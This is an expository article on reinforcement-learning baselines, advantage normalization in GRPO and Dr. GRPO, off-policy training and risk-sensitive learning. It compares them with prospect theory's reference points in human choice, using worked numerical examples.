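# Reward baselines, advantage normalization and group ranking: when training devices give an agent a reference point

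## Reference points in choice and baselines in training

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Companies now use it to teach large language models to solve mathematics problems and write code. Many of its methods adjust the raw reward before the learning step by comparing it with, for example, an average of past rewards or the rewards of other attempts at the same problem.

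People also judge outcomes by their distance from a comparison point, a habit economists and psychologists call reference dependence. An employee who counted on a bonus of 1,000 and gets 600 may feel 400 poorer, despite being 600 richer. Moving the comparison point can change a person's choice even when the final outcomes stay fixed. Much training uses differences from a comparison point too, but this often doesn't imply that the trained agent will judge outcomes the same way. Explaining why takes a little of the mathematics of both choice and training.

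### A value function with a reference point

The standard model of the human habit is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and put numbers on it. In their model a person does not attach value to a final outcome x. Value attaches to the gap x − r, where r is the reference point, often whatever the person already has. Writing y for that gap, the value function is

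v(y) = y^0.88 for gains, and v(y) = −2.25 × (−y)^0.88 for losses.

The two numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. The 2.25 puts a kink in the curve at the reference point, so a loss counts for more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. This is called loss aversion. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the students required a median potential gain of $202. The exponent of 0.88 bends the curve on either side of the kink, so each further dollar matters a little less the farther it lies from r. This favors caution among gains and gambling among losses. When the larger gain or loss had a probability of at least one half, the students' choices were risk-averse 88% of the time for gains and risk-seeking 87% of the time for losses.

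An example shows how the reference point works. Someone can leave the room with 50 for certain, or flip a coin and leave with 0 or 100.

| Reference point r | Value of the sure 50 | Value of the coin flip | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 28.8 | the sure 50 |
| 50 | 0 | −19.5 | the sure 50 |
| 100 | −70.4 | −64.7 | the coin flip |

An experimenter can change r without changing the final outcomes. If the experimenter offers a person either 50 or a coin flip for 100, r is probably 0. If the experimenter first gives the person 100, then asks them to choose between returning 50 and flipping a coin to return everything or nothing, r is probably 100. In both versions, the person ends up with either a certain 50 or an even chance of 100 or nothing. (The table leaves out prospect theory's account of how people distort probabilities, but with the 1992 estimates, including it would only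 widen the margins at r = 0 and r = 100.) *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) reports that reversals like this are common in experiments.

The kink doesn't contribute to the change in preference between r = 0 and r = 100, because at r = 100 the factor of 2.25 multiplies both options alike. But the kink can change a preference even without curvature. Suppose the value function consists of two straight lines, with slope 1 for gains and 2.25 for losses, and the top prize rises to 120. At r = 0 the coin flip is worth 60 and beats the sure 50. At r = 50 the coin flip offers an even chance of gaining 70 or losing 50, so it is worth 35 − 56.25 = −21.25, and the sure 50, now worth 0, is the better option.

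If the value function is a single straight line, with the same slope for gains and losses, the ranking of options does not depend on the reference point r. When v(x − r) = c(x − r), an option's average value is c times its average outcome, minus cr, and cr is the same for every option. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write the value function with separate slopes and exponents for gains and losses, and they list exponents of 1 as the risk-neutral case. As the two-line example shows, that is true only if the slopes also match.

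So subtracting a reference point does nothing to choice by itself. It needs a kink or a curve to act on.

### Policy gradients and the baseline

An agent's policy is its rule for acting: a probability π(a) for every available action a, computed from adjustable parameters. In a language model the parameters are the network's weights, and the action can be a whole written answer. A policy-gradient method samples an action, observes the return R (the total reward that follows), and moves the parameters a small step along

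R × ∇ log π(a).

The second factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely the fastest. The return scales the step, so higher-scoring actions get larger updates. Averaged over many samples, the steps increase the expected return. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published the classic version of this method, REINFORCE, in 1992.

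This works but it is noisy. Suppose every action returns either 99 or 101. Then every sampled action gets a large push upward, and the useful information, a difference of 2, emerges only once many pushes have partly cancelled. The usual remedy is to subtract a number b first:

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a).

The number b is the baseline, and R − b is the advantage. With b = 100, the update slightly raises the probability of the better action and slightly lowers that of the worse one. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013) lists two older names for the baseline in a footnote, "reinforcement comparison" and "reference reward". Both sound like terms from prospect theory. But a baseline that does not depend on the sampled action changes only the noise in the updates. The average update stays the same because the probabilities of all the actions must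 sum to one.

Baselines have little to do with aspiration, as a 1990 result of Peter Dayan's, which Weaver and Tao rederive, shows most clearly. For an agent with two actions, the least noisy baseline weights each action's mean reward by the probability of the *other* action. Suppose the agent takes action A 90% of the time for a reward of 10, and otherwise takes action B for a reward of 0. Its average reward is 9, but the best baseline is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. With that baseline, every sample of either action gives exactly the correct update. This removes all the noise, even though 1 would be a strange standard for judging outcomes when the agent usually gets 10.

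### GRPO and Dr. GRPO

For language models, a common method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the return. That network is usually about as large as the model in training, and expensive to run. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a scorer rates each one, and each answer's advantage is

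A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

The standard deviation measures the spread of the rewards around their mean. Every token, or word fragment, in an answer gets that answer's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 16, with the same formula and a much larger model.

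A group of four answers with rewards 3, 9, 11 and 17 has a mean reward of 10. The deviations are −7, −1, 1 and 7, and their squares average 25, so the standard deviation is 5. Dividing each deviation by 5 gives advantages of −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. The training step makes the two answers above the mean more likely and the two below it less likely. Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which shrinks the outer pair of advantages to about ±1.21. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-optimization methods, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

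The answer that scored 9 has an advantage of −0.2. If the other three answers had scored 3, 5 and 7, the mean would have been 6 and its advantage would have been about +1.34. GRPO has gains and losses if "gain" and "loss" mean only the sign of the advantage in a training step.

Because GRPO also divides by the spread, it discards the size of the differences between rewards within a question. Rewards of 9.3, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.7 have the same mean as the original four and a tenth of the spread, and they produce the same advantages. This gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers score alike. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) called this a question-level difficulty bias and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), that keeps the group mean but doesn't divide by the spread. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's contribution by the answer's length,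 which had reduced the penalty on long wrong answers. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), illustrates the difficulty bias with eight answers that split seven to one. Under GRPO, the single differing answer gets an advantage with a magnitude of about 2.65, compared with 1 for every answer in an even split.

In the four-answer example, Dr. GRPO's advantages are −7, −1, 1 and 7. A baseline should be independent of the sampled action, and the group mean is not quite independent because it includes the answer under evaluation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that subtracting the whole group's mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the *other* answers, up to a constant factor. For the answer that scored 17, the other three average 7.67, and the difference of 9.33 is 4/3 of Dr. GRPO's advantage of 7. The same factor applies to all four answers and amounts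 to a slightly different step size, so Dr. GRPO's advantage is a plain baseline subtraction.

### Three places for a comparison point

A comparison point can appear in a single update, in the objective that the updates increase on average, or in the choices of the trained policy. People who infer "this model cares about relative outcomes" from "this method scores answers relative to the group" usually go from the update to the choices without checking whether the objective also contains a comparison point.

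Between them lies the implied objective, the quantity that the expected update climbs. It may differ from the average reward that the designer wrote down. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, show what a reference point looks like at this level, because they put one there on purpose. Their agent maximizes the prospect-theory value of its total reward, measured from a fixed point x₀. With the distortion of probabilities switched off, their update is

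v(R − x₀) × ∇ log π(a).

Compare that with (R − b) × ∇ log π(a). If v is a straight line of slope 1, the two are the same formula: x₀ becomes a baseline and drops out of the objective. If v has a kink or a curve, x₀ stays in, and agents trained with different values of x₀ can learn to prefer different things. The whole difference between a baseline and a reference point, at this level, is whether something bends the result of the subtraction before it multiplies the gradient. (Ratliff and Mazumdar put the bend elsewhere, in the agent's errors of prediction.)

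GRPO's division by the spread is hard to classify because it is neither a plain subtraction nor a fixed curve, but it does change the objective. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out the result for answers that a checker marks right or wrong. If p is the chance of a right answer to a question, Dr. GRPO optimizes the average of p, while GRPO with large groups optimizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, a curve that is steepest near 0 and near 1. Changing the objective does not by itself introduce a reference point, so whether this objective contains one needs a separate argument.

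Once training ends, the parameters are fixed, and the model answers users' questions without a scorer, a group or a baseline b. Bay and Yearick make the same point about repeated sampling, which happens during training but not when somebody chats with the model. If a deployed model treats 50 as a loss in one conversation and a gain in another, the cause must be something in the prompt, acting on whatever the weights encode. This could happen even if every baseline had cancelled perfectly in training, because language models first train on human writing, which contains many discussions of gains and losses.

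An objective with a reference point does not guarantee the full human pattern either. Training an agent like Lepel and Barakat's on the coin-flip problem will push it toward gambling if x₀ = 100 and toward the sure 50 if x₀ = 0. Either way, it learns one fixed response. Describing the same outcomes differently afterwards would change its choice only if the description was part of its input and training had tied x₀ to it.

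### A test for genuine dependence

The coin-flip table already contains a test that can sort these cases, which is to move the comparison point while keeping the outcomes on offer and their probabilities fixed. If the choice changes, the reference dependence is genuine. Otherwise it is spurious, even if the formulas look like prospect theory.

For a training device, moving the comparison point means training twice, keeping each outcome's reward the same but changing b, x₀ or the comparison group. The policies to compare are those the updates favor on average, since two finite runs will differ somewhat through sampling noise alone. For a finished language model, moving the comparison point means writing two prompts that lead to the same final outcomes from different starting points, as in the two versions of the coin-flip offer. A device can fail the training test while the model it trained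 passes the prompt test, for reasons unrelated to the device.

An agent can have a risk attitude without having a reference point. It has a risk attitude whenever its choices depend on the spread or shape of the outcomes as well as on their average. For example, an agent that values a final outcome x at √x is averse to risk, because it prefers the sure 50, worth 7.07, to the coin flip, worth 5. But its value function contains no r, so it computes √50 whether the 50 is described as a gain or a loss. An agent that maximizes the average outcome minus a penalty for variance is a slightly harder case, because variance measures distance from a comparison point, the option's own average. But that average cannot change while the outcomes stay fixed.

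The distinction also shows up in data on people. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students to name the prize that would make an even gamble between losing $50 and winning the prize as attractive as an even gamble between losing $20 and winning $50. The median answer was $112, so a loss $30 larger required a prize $62 larger. Then they added $70 to each of the three fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose anything, and a low outcome $30 smaller required a high outcome only $29 larger. This reverses the test by moving the outcomes past a fixed reference point. Rank-dependent models, which allow for risk attitudes by reweighting probabilities but have no reference point, could not account for so large an effect from so small a shift.

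## Subtracting a constant from returns or rewards

Suppose an agent has two actions, one that returns 5 and one that returns 10. With a baseline of 0, both returns count as gains in the training step, and with a baseline of 100 both count as losses. On average the two baselines produce exactly the same update, whereas changing a reference point should affect what the agent learns to prefer. Williams proved that the updates are equal on average for REINFORCE, and Weaver and Tao repeat the proof in a few lines.

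### Why a baseline cancels

The update is (R − b) × ∇ log π(a). Its average is the average of R × ∇ log π(a), which is the update without a baseline, minus the average of b × ∇ log π(a). The proof shows that this last average is zero. Since the agent takes each action a with probability π(a), the average is a sum over all the actions:

1. Start from Σ π(a) × b × ∇ log π(a).
2. This equals b × Σ π(a) × ∇ log π(a), because b is the same for every action and can move outside the sum.
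3. This equals b × Σ π(a) × ∇π(a)/π(a), because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity inside it, divided by that quantity.
4. This equals b × Σ ∇π(a), because the two π(a) cancel.
5. This equals b × ∇(Σ π(a)), because a sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum.
6. The probabilities always sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is 0, so the result is 0.

The proof holds even if b is far from the average return. The baseline can also differ between questions, as long as it is the same for every possible answer to a given question. Weaver and Tao point out that Marbach and Tsitsiklis (1998) warned of a bias proportional to the gap between the baseline and the average reward, but did not notice that the constant of proportionality is zero.

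For a numerical check, suppose action A returns 5 and action B returns 10, and the agent takes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A parameter θ controls the choice, with π(A) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Then ∇ log π(A) is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and ∇ log π(B) is −0.8.

| Baseline | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | 10 × (−0.8) = −8 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−8) = −0.8 |
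| 100 | −95 × 0.2 = −19 | −90 × (−0.8) = 72 | 0.8 × (−19) + 0.2 × 72 = −0.8 |

A negative update lowers θ and moves the agent toward B, the better action. With b = 0, every sample makes the sampled action more likely, and the rare but large pushes toward B outweigh the pushes toward A. With b = 100, every sample makes the sampled action less likely, and the agent drifts away from A because it samples A so often. The updates are much noisier with b = 100: their standard deviation is 36.4 instead of 3.6. But moving the comparison point from 0 to 100 while the outcomes stay fixed does not change where training is heading, so the reference dependence here is spurious.

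### A baseline that includes the answer's own reward

GRPO and Dr. GRPO don't quite satisfy step 2 of the proof, because the group mean includes the answer's own reward. For Dr. GRPO, the effect is easy to work out. In a group of G answers, the advantage of answer i is

R_i − (R_1 + … + R_G)/G = (1 − 1/G) × R_i − (sum of the other rewards)/G.

The model writes each answer independently, so the other rewards in the group do not depend on answer i. They are therefore a valid baseline, and their contribution to the update averages to zero. This leaves (1 − 1/G) × R_i, so the expected update is the ordinary one multiplied by (G − 1)/G, which is about 0.94 for a group of 16 and 0.98 for a group of 64.

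This holds for the two-action agent with groups of two. If both samples are the same action, both advantages are 0. A mixed pair has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and a mean of 7.5, so A's advantage is −2.5 and B's is 2.5. The two updates are −2.5 × 0.2 = −0.5 and 2.5 × (−0.8) = −2, which average −1.25. Multiplying this average by 0.32 gives −0.4, half of the −0.8 in the table.

The factor only makes the steps smaller. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) removes it by dividing each group's total by G − 1 instead of G.

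All of this concerns the average of a single update, and assumes that the samples come from the current policy and that b is subtracted once from the whole return. A baseline can matter when any of these conditions fails.

### How a low baseline can lock in a poor action

An agent in training follows one random sequence of updates rather than the average update, and each update affects which actions it samples next. Two baselines with the same average update can therefore lead it to different policies.

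Some baselines make the updates much noisier than others, which is the obvious explanation for differences in their results. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, designed an experiment to rule out this explanation. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at some value b*. Baselines of b* + 0.5 and b* − 0.5 therefore give exactly the same variance, so any difference between their results must have another cause.

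Their agent had three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. It initially took the worst action about 88% of the time and the best about 0.6%. They trained it 15 times with each baseline, using natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the update for a sampled action by that action's probability, so rare actions get large updates when sampled.

With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best action, though some took a long time. With the lower baseline, the runs settled quickly, but some settled on the action with a reward of 0.7. Some runs with b*, the least noisy baseline, also ended at that action. Using the agent's current average reward as the baseline led to the best action.

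The sign of R − b explains this. When the baseline is low, most returns exceed it, so whatever the agent does becomes more likely, and the agent does it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. When the baseline is high, most returns fall below it, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it just did and more likely to try something else. This behavior, which they call non-committal, can be slow, but it makes the agent less likely to get stuck.

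In a problem with two actions that earn rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of −1 gives even the worthless action an advantage of +1, so taking it makes it more likely. Chung and colleagues ran 100 agents for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the agents converged on the worthless action. They also proved that for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the worthless action forever. A fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this because it gives the good action a positive advantage and the worthless action a negative one, so every sample makes the good action more likely.

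The same reasoning explains the failures of b* with three actions. b*, the least noisy baseline, can fall below 0.7, and sampling the second-best action then makes that action more likely. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, the updates are noisier, but the agent reaches the best action with probability 1.

Chung and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 10-by-10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. When the baseline was 1 below the value that makes updates least noisy, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines got more reward but did not fully converge to the best policy.

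The proofs of failure apply to natural policy gradient. For plain policy gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that the agent with two actions eventually reaches the better one. But in their experiments with a negative baseline, it could stay stuck near the worse one.

Mei and colleagues (2023) later showed in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that the agent's current average reward is a good baseline for natural policy gradient because it slows the agent's commitment to an action. Lower variance cannot be the reason, because the variance grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty, with or without the baseline.

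Suppose an agent keeps sampling the same poor action. If rewards are positive and there is no baseline, each sample pushes the policy toward that action at least as strongly as the last. The probability of all other actions then shrinks exponentially, which can be so fast that the agent may never try one. If the baseline is the current average reward, that average approaches the poor action's reward as the policy concentrates on that action. The action's advantage fades toward zero, and the probability of trying something else falls no faster than 1/t after t steps. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent is guaranteed to try another action eventually. Once it has found better actions and takes them often enough, the average rises above the poor action's reward, and the poor action begins to lose probability.

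Mei and colleagues prove that this leads to the best action with probability 1, but it can take many steps. In one of their simulations, with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the agent started with 88% of its probability on an action worth 0.95 and took about 8 million steps to move on to the action worth 0.97.

An agent with the low baseline that ends up at 0.7 has stopped exploring too early; it has not learned to prefer 0.7 to 1. At any given policy, the expected update is the same under both baselines and points toward a higher average reward. If the agent followed the expected update exactly instead of sampling, the baseline would not affect its path. The baseline does change behavior here, which matters to anyone training an agent. But this is not reference dependence under the test, because the baseline does not change which policy the updates point toward on average.

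### Samples from an older policy

Step 4 of the proof cancels the probability with which the action was sampled against the probability inside the logarithm, which works only if the two are equal. In language-model training they often differ. Writing and scoring answers is slow, so engineers run it in parallel with the updates, and the answers come from a copy of the model that is some steps out of date.

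Call the older policy μ. Averaged over its samples, the baseline term is

b × Σ μ(a) × ∇π(a)/π(a) = b × ∇ Σ μ(a) × log π(a),

and in general this is not zero. The sum on the right is the average log-probability that the current policy gives to the older policy's actions, so following its gradient means imitating the older policy. Because the update subtracts the term, a positive baseline pushes the current policy away from the older one, and a negative baseline pulls it back. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, prove this in general.

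In the two-action example, the baseline adds b × (π(A) − μ(A)) to the average update, where π is the agent's current policy and μ is the policy that generated the samples. This term is zero when the two policies agree. Suppose the agent still takes A with probability 0.8, but the samples come from an older policy that took A and B equally often. The baseline then adds 0.3b. With b = 0, the average update is −3.5, which favors the better action, B. With b = 20, it is +2.5, and training makes the worse action, A, more likely.

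Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such training ends if it continues on samples from the same older policy. Their method applies the plain policy-gradient update to those samples, with a baseline V that the designer chooses. This climbs the average, over the older policy's answers y, of

(r(y) − V) × log π(y),

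where r(y) is the reward. If V is below the older policy's average reward, the final probability of each answer is proportional to μ(y) × (r(y) − V) − τ, or zero if that is negative. The threshold τ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Applying their result to the example with actions A and B, where the older policy's average reward is 7.5, gives the following.

| V | Final probability of A (returns 5) | Final probability of B (returns 10) |
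|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |

The rewards and the sampling policy are the same in every row. (When V is above 7.5, the result also depends on where training starts. The last row assumes the agent starts out taking A with probability 0.8.)

When an agent has many actions, raising V can eliminate the best one, even though a higher V appears to help up to a point. Arnal and colleagues simulated an agent with 100 actions and an older policy whose average reward was about 0.54. Many actions kept some probability in the final policy when V was below 0.54, but only one did when V was at or above it, and it was not the best one. Further rounds of training could not fix this, because the agent never samples an action with zero probability.

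They then trained small language models on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and refreshed the sampling copy every 250 steps. The baseline was the group mean plus a fixed shift. Training accuracy tended to improve as the shift approached 0 from below. At 0 and above, it collapsed, and larger shifts made it collapse sooner. When they repeated the run with a shift of 0 seven times, all seven runs collapsed. They suggest a shift of about −0.1. (*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a later analysis of such weightings, gives their recommendation as +0.01, which has the opposite sign.)

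Le Roux and colleagues explain why negative advantages are dangerous with old samples. A training step can always lower the log-probability of a wrong answer further, because logarithms have no lower limit. In on-policy training, this stops once the model no longer generates the answer. With samples from an older policy, the answer keeps appearing in the training data, so training keeps lowering its log-probability.

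The standard remedy is to multiply each sample's update by the importance ratio π(a)/μ(a), which replaces μ(a) with π(a) in the sum so that the baseline cancels again. But the ratio for a long answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so it varies widely, and practitioners often cap it. With a cap, the baseline may no longer cancel completely. In the two-action example, capping the ratio at 1 leaves a contribution of 0.06b, compared with 0.3b without any ratio.

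Le Roux and colleagues measured how much the baseline matters in their own method, TOPR, which applies the capped ratio to wrong answers and no ratio to right ones. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline c gives each right answer a weight of 1 − c and each wrong answer a weight of 1 + c, so changing the baseline is like changing the mix of right and wrong answers in the data. They trained on 50,000 answers to grade-school mathematics problems, of which either 10% or 50% were right. In both cases, test accuracy peaked when the reweighted share of right answers was around 10–20%. For the half-right data, this takes a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, far above the average reward of 0. When they applied the capped ratio to right answers too, the best accuracy was slightly higher, but accuracy fell more when the baseline was too high.

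These results seem to contradict the advice to keep the baseline below the average. The ratio probably explains the difference, because it weakens the push against a wrong answer as the current model becomes less likely to give it. Without the ratio, a high baseline is much riskier.

If lowering the baseline pulls the model toward the older policy, asymmetric REINFORCE is partly imitation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) described it as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that makes the model imitate the older policy's answers. Cao and colleagues later extended this interpretation to training that also penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed reference model. They show that lowering the group-mean baseline by δ adds exactly δ times the update for imitating the older policy's answers, both right and wrong.

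Without the shift, their guarantee that training finds a good policy requires samples that cover everything any candidate policy might do. With it, they show that training does nearly as well as any policy the samples cover, because imitation discourages the model from straying into answers that the data barely cover. The shift in their proof shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions.

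Unlike lock-in, this meets the test for genuine dependence, because two designers who agree on every reward and use the same samples, but choose different values of V, are training toward different policies. V still has little in common with the reference point in prospect theory, since it introduces no loss aversion or risk attitude. The expected update is linear in the reward, so replacing A's certain 5 with a coin flip between 0 and 10 does not change it, whatever the value of V. V controls how closely the new policy stays to the old one, and its effect on the expected update disappears when the samples come from the current policy.

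### Tasks that can end

A baseline is subtracted once from the whole return. Designers can also subtract a constant c from the reward at every step, which lowers the return of a T-step episode by c × T. If the agent can influence the number of steps, the amount subtracted depends on its actions, unlike a baseline, and step 2 of the proof fails.

Suppose finishing a task takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end, while stopping at once gives 0, so the agent should finish. If we subtract 0.2 from the reward at every step, the return for finishing becomes 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, while the return for stopping is still 0, and the agent learns to stop. Stopping becomes better once more than 0.1 is subtracted per step. Subtracting a baseline of 0.2 from each return instead would give 0.8 for finishing and −0.2 for stopping, so finishing would still be better.

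Adding a constant to the reward at each step has the opposite effect and favors taking longer. With an extra 0.2 per step, collecting a prize of 1 in 10 steps returns 3, but taking 50 steps to collect the same prize returns 11. Similarly, in language-model training, subtracting a constant from each answer's score only shifts the baseline, but subtracting a constant for every token penalizes longer answers.

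This changes behavior reliably, and more samples or exact updates would not remove the effect. But the test requires the outcomes to stay fixed, and the shift changes what they are worth by penalizing each step. The agent is therefore not treating the same outcomes as gains in one case and losses in the other. The new returns can be written as −1 and 0 without mentioning a comparison point, and an ordinary maximizer of average reward would make the same choice. The shift also has no effect on choices between options of equal length. An agent choosing between a certain 1 after 10 steps and a coin flip for 2 after 10 steps is indifferent both before and after the shift, because both options lose 2.

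In a continuing task, one that never ends, such as managing a warehouse's stock, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences, because every course of action has the same endless run of steps ahead of it. Algorithms for such tasks usually discount the future, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k for some γ slightly below 1. A constant c added to every reward then adds c × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state. With γ = 0.99, a shift of −0.2 lowers every value by 20.

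*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses this by keeping an estimate of the agent's average reward per step and subtracting it from every reward. Its simplest example is a loop of three states in which one step gives a reward of 3 and the others give 0. With γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After centering, they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Only the differences between states matter for choosing, and these are the same in both versions, but a neural network can learn them much more easily when it doesn't also have to learn a large common offset.

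Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, added 100 to every reward in 15 continuing tasks with simulated robots and trained four standard algorithms on each. Performance dropped for almost every combination of task and algorithm, even after they subtracted the extra 100 from the score, but centering the rewards removed the drop. Without centering, the algorithm PPO lost 99% of its lead over random actions on a swimming robot.

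Reward centering compares rewards with the agent's own average reward, which rises as the agent improves, much as people get used to a higher income. But this average is subtracted equally from every option, so it cannot change which option is best. The robots that did badly with the extra 100 had the same best policy as before, but their algorithms failed to find it.

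## Weighting gains and losses differently during learning

A baseline cancels out because the training step gives a result 1 below it the same weight as a result 1 above it, with the opposite sign. If the step gives shortfalls double weight, the baseline may no longer cancel out, and the agent may learn to turn down a gamble it would otherwise take. Whether the baseline then works like the reference point in prospect theory depends on what sets it.

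### Learning the value of a gamble from surprises

In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q of each action's value instead of adjusting probabilities directly. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, it moves the estimate a small fraction α of the way toward r:

Q ← Q + α × (r − Q).

The prediction error, r − Q, is positive when the outcome is better than the agent expected. In a task with several steps, r also includes the discounted value of the best next action. The estimate Q settles at the action's average reward, where the errors average zero.

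Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, pass the error through a function u first:

Q ← Q + α × u(r − Q).

In a simple version that Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002, u multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ. With κ = 1/3, the factors are 2/3 and 4/3, so a negative error counts twice as much as a positive error of the same size.

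Suppose an action pays +1 or −1 on a fair coin flip. The estimate v settles where the upward and downward moves balance:

½ × (1 − v) = ½ × 2 × (v + 1).

If a fair coin flip gives a reward of +1 or −1 and learning counts shortfalls double, the agent's estimate v of the flip's value balances where 1 − v = 2(v + 1), so v = −1/3. At that value, a win is 4/3 above the estimate and a loss is 2/3 below it, which doubles to 4/3. An agent that picks the action with the higher estimate will therefore accept a sure loss of 0.2 to avoid the flip, even though the flip averages 0.

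The agent compares outcomes with an expectation, but nobody can move that expectation for long. Shen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the same values wherever they start, provided that the agent keeps trying every action and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. An agent that begins by expecting 100 from the coin flip also ends up at −1/3. (The proof needs the slope of u to stay finite, and prospect theory's power curve is infinitely steep at zero. Ratliff and Mazumdar, who use the same learning rule, add a small constant inside the power to fix this.)

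Adding a constant to every outcome doesn't change the agent's preference either, because it adds the same constant to every value. If the flip pays 101 or 99, its value is 99.67, and the agent still prefers a sure 99.8. Each action's comparison point depends only on that action's own outcomes, as with the agent that penalizes variance, so under the test this is a risk attitude, not reference dependence. Similarly, in economics, *Reference Points and Learning* (Beggs, 2021) shows that some learning models whose reference points adjust to experience lead to recursive preferences, which value a course of events by combining what happens now with the value of what follows.

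### How much of prospect theory an S-shaped function reproduces

Shen and colleagues also claim that an S-shaped u can reproduce key effects of prospect theory without the theory's separate curve for distorting probabilities, because bending the errors changes how much each outcome's probability counts. The coin flip's value of −1/3 lies a third of the way from −1 to +1, so the agent values the flip as a risk-neutral agent would value a one-in-three chance of winning.

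A kink alone always makes the better outcome count as less likely than it is. Shen and colleagues plot two functions that raise some probabilities and lower others. The first squares the errors, with u(y) = 0.5y² for positive errors and −y² for negative ones. If the outcome is either +1 or −1, a 1% chance of +1 then counts as 6.6%, and a 99% chance counts as 88%. People also give too much weight to rare prizes and too little to near-certain ones.

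The second function takes square roots, so it flattens away from zero as prospect theory's value function does. But it turns a 1% chance into less than 0.01% and a 99% chance into 99.98%, the opposite of the human pattern. Shen and colleagues say this matches how people weigh losses, but in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates people overweight rare losses as well as rare gains. The first function distorts probabilities as people do but has the wrong curvature, so neither function matches prospect theory in both respects.

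The method also can't reproduce the switch from avoiding risk among gains to seeking it among losses. Subtracting 100 from every outcome turns a choice among gains into one among losses, but once its estimates have settled, this agent must choose the same way in both cases.

Still, the method describes some human learning well. Shen and colleagues had 30 adults play stockbrokers who could invest up to 3 euros in each of three decisions per round, for 80 rounds. Bold investing was best, earning an average of 90 per round, while the most cautious path lost 9.75. But 6 players mostly followed the cautious path, and another 7 didn't settle on any path.

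The researchers fitted three models to these choices and scored them with a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. The model that applies a nonlinear function to prediction errors scored 500 below standard Q-learning. A model that instead applied one to the money, with the kink fixed at zero profit, scored only 23 below standard Q-learning. The players seem to have judged results more against what they had learned to expect than against zero.

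### Putting a kink after the baseline

In a policy-gradient method, the designer can hold the comparison point fixed while the agent learns. Suppose the baseline is a constant b and the update is

u(R − b) × ∇ log π(a),

where u leaves positive advantages alone and doubles negative ones. On average, this update increases the expected value of u(R − b). The agent can flip a coin for +1 or −1, or take a sure −0.2.

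| Baseline b | Score of the coin flip | Score of the sure −0.2 | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.0 | 1.8 | the coin flip |
| 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5 | 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4 | the sure −0.2 |
| 2 | ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−6) = −4.0 | 2 × (−2.2) = −4.4 | the coin flip |

The outcomes are the same in every row, and only the baseline b changes. This meets the test for genuine dependence, so the baseline has become a reference point. The samples come from the current policy, so the effect doesn't require stale data, unlike the effect of shifting the baseline in asymmetric REINFORCE.

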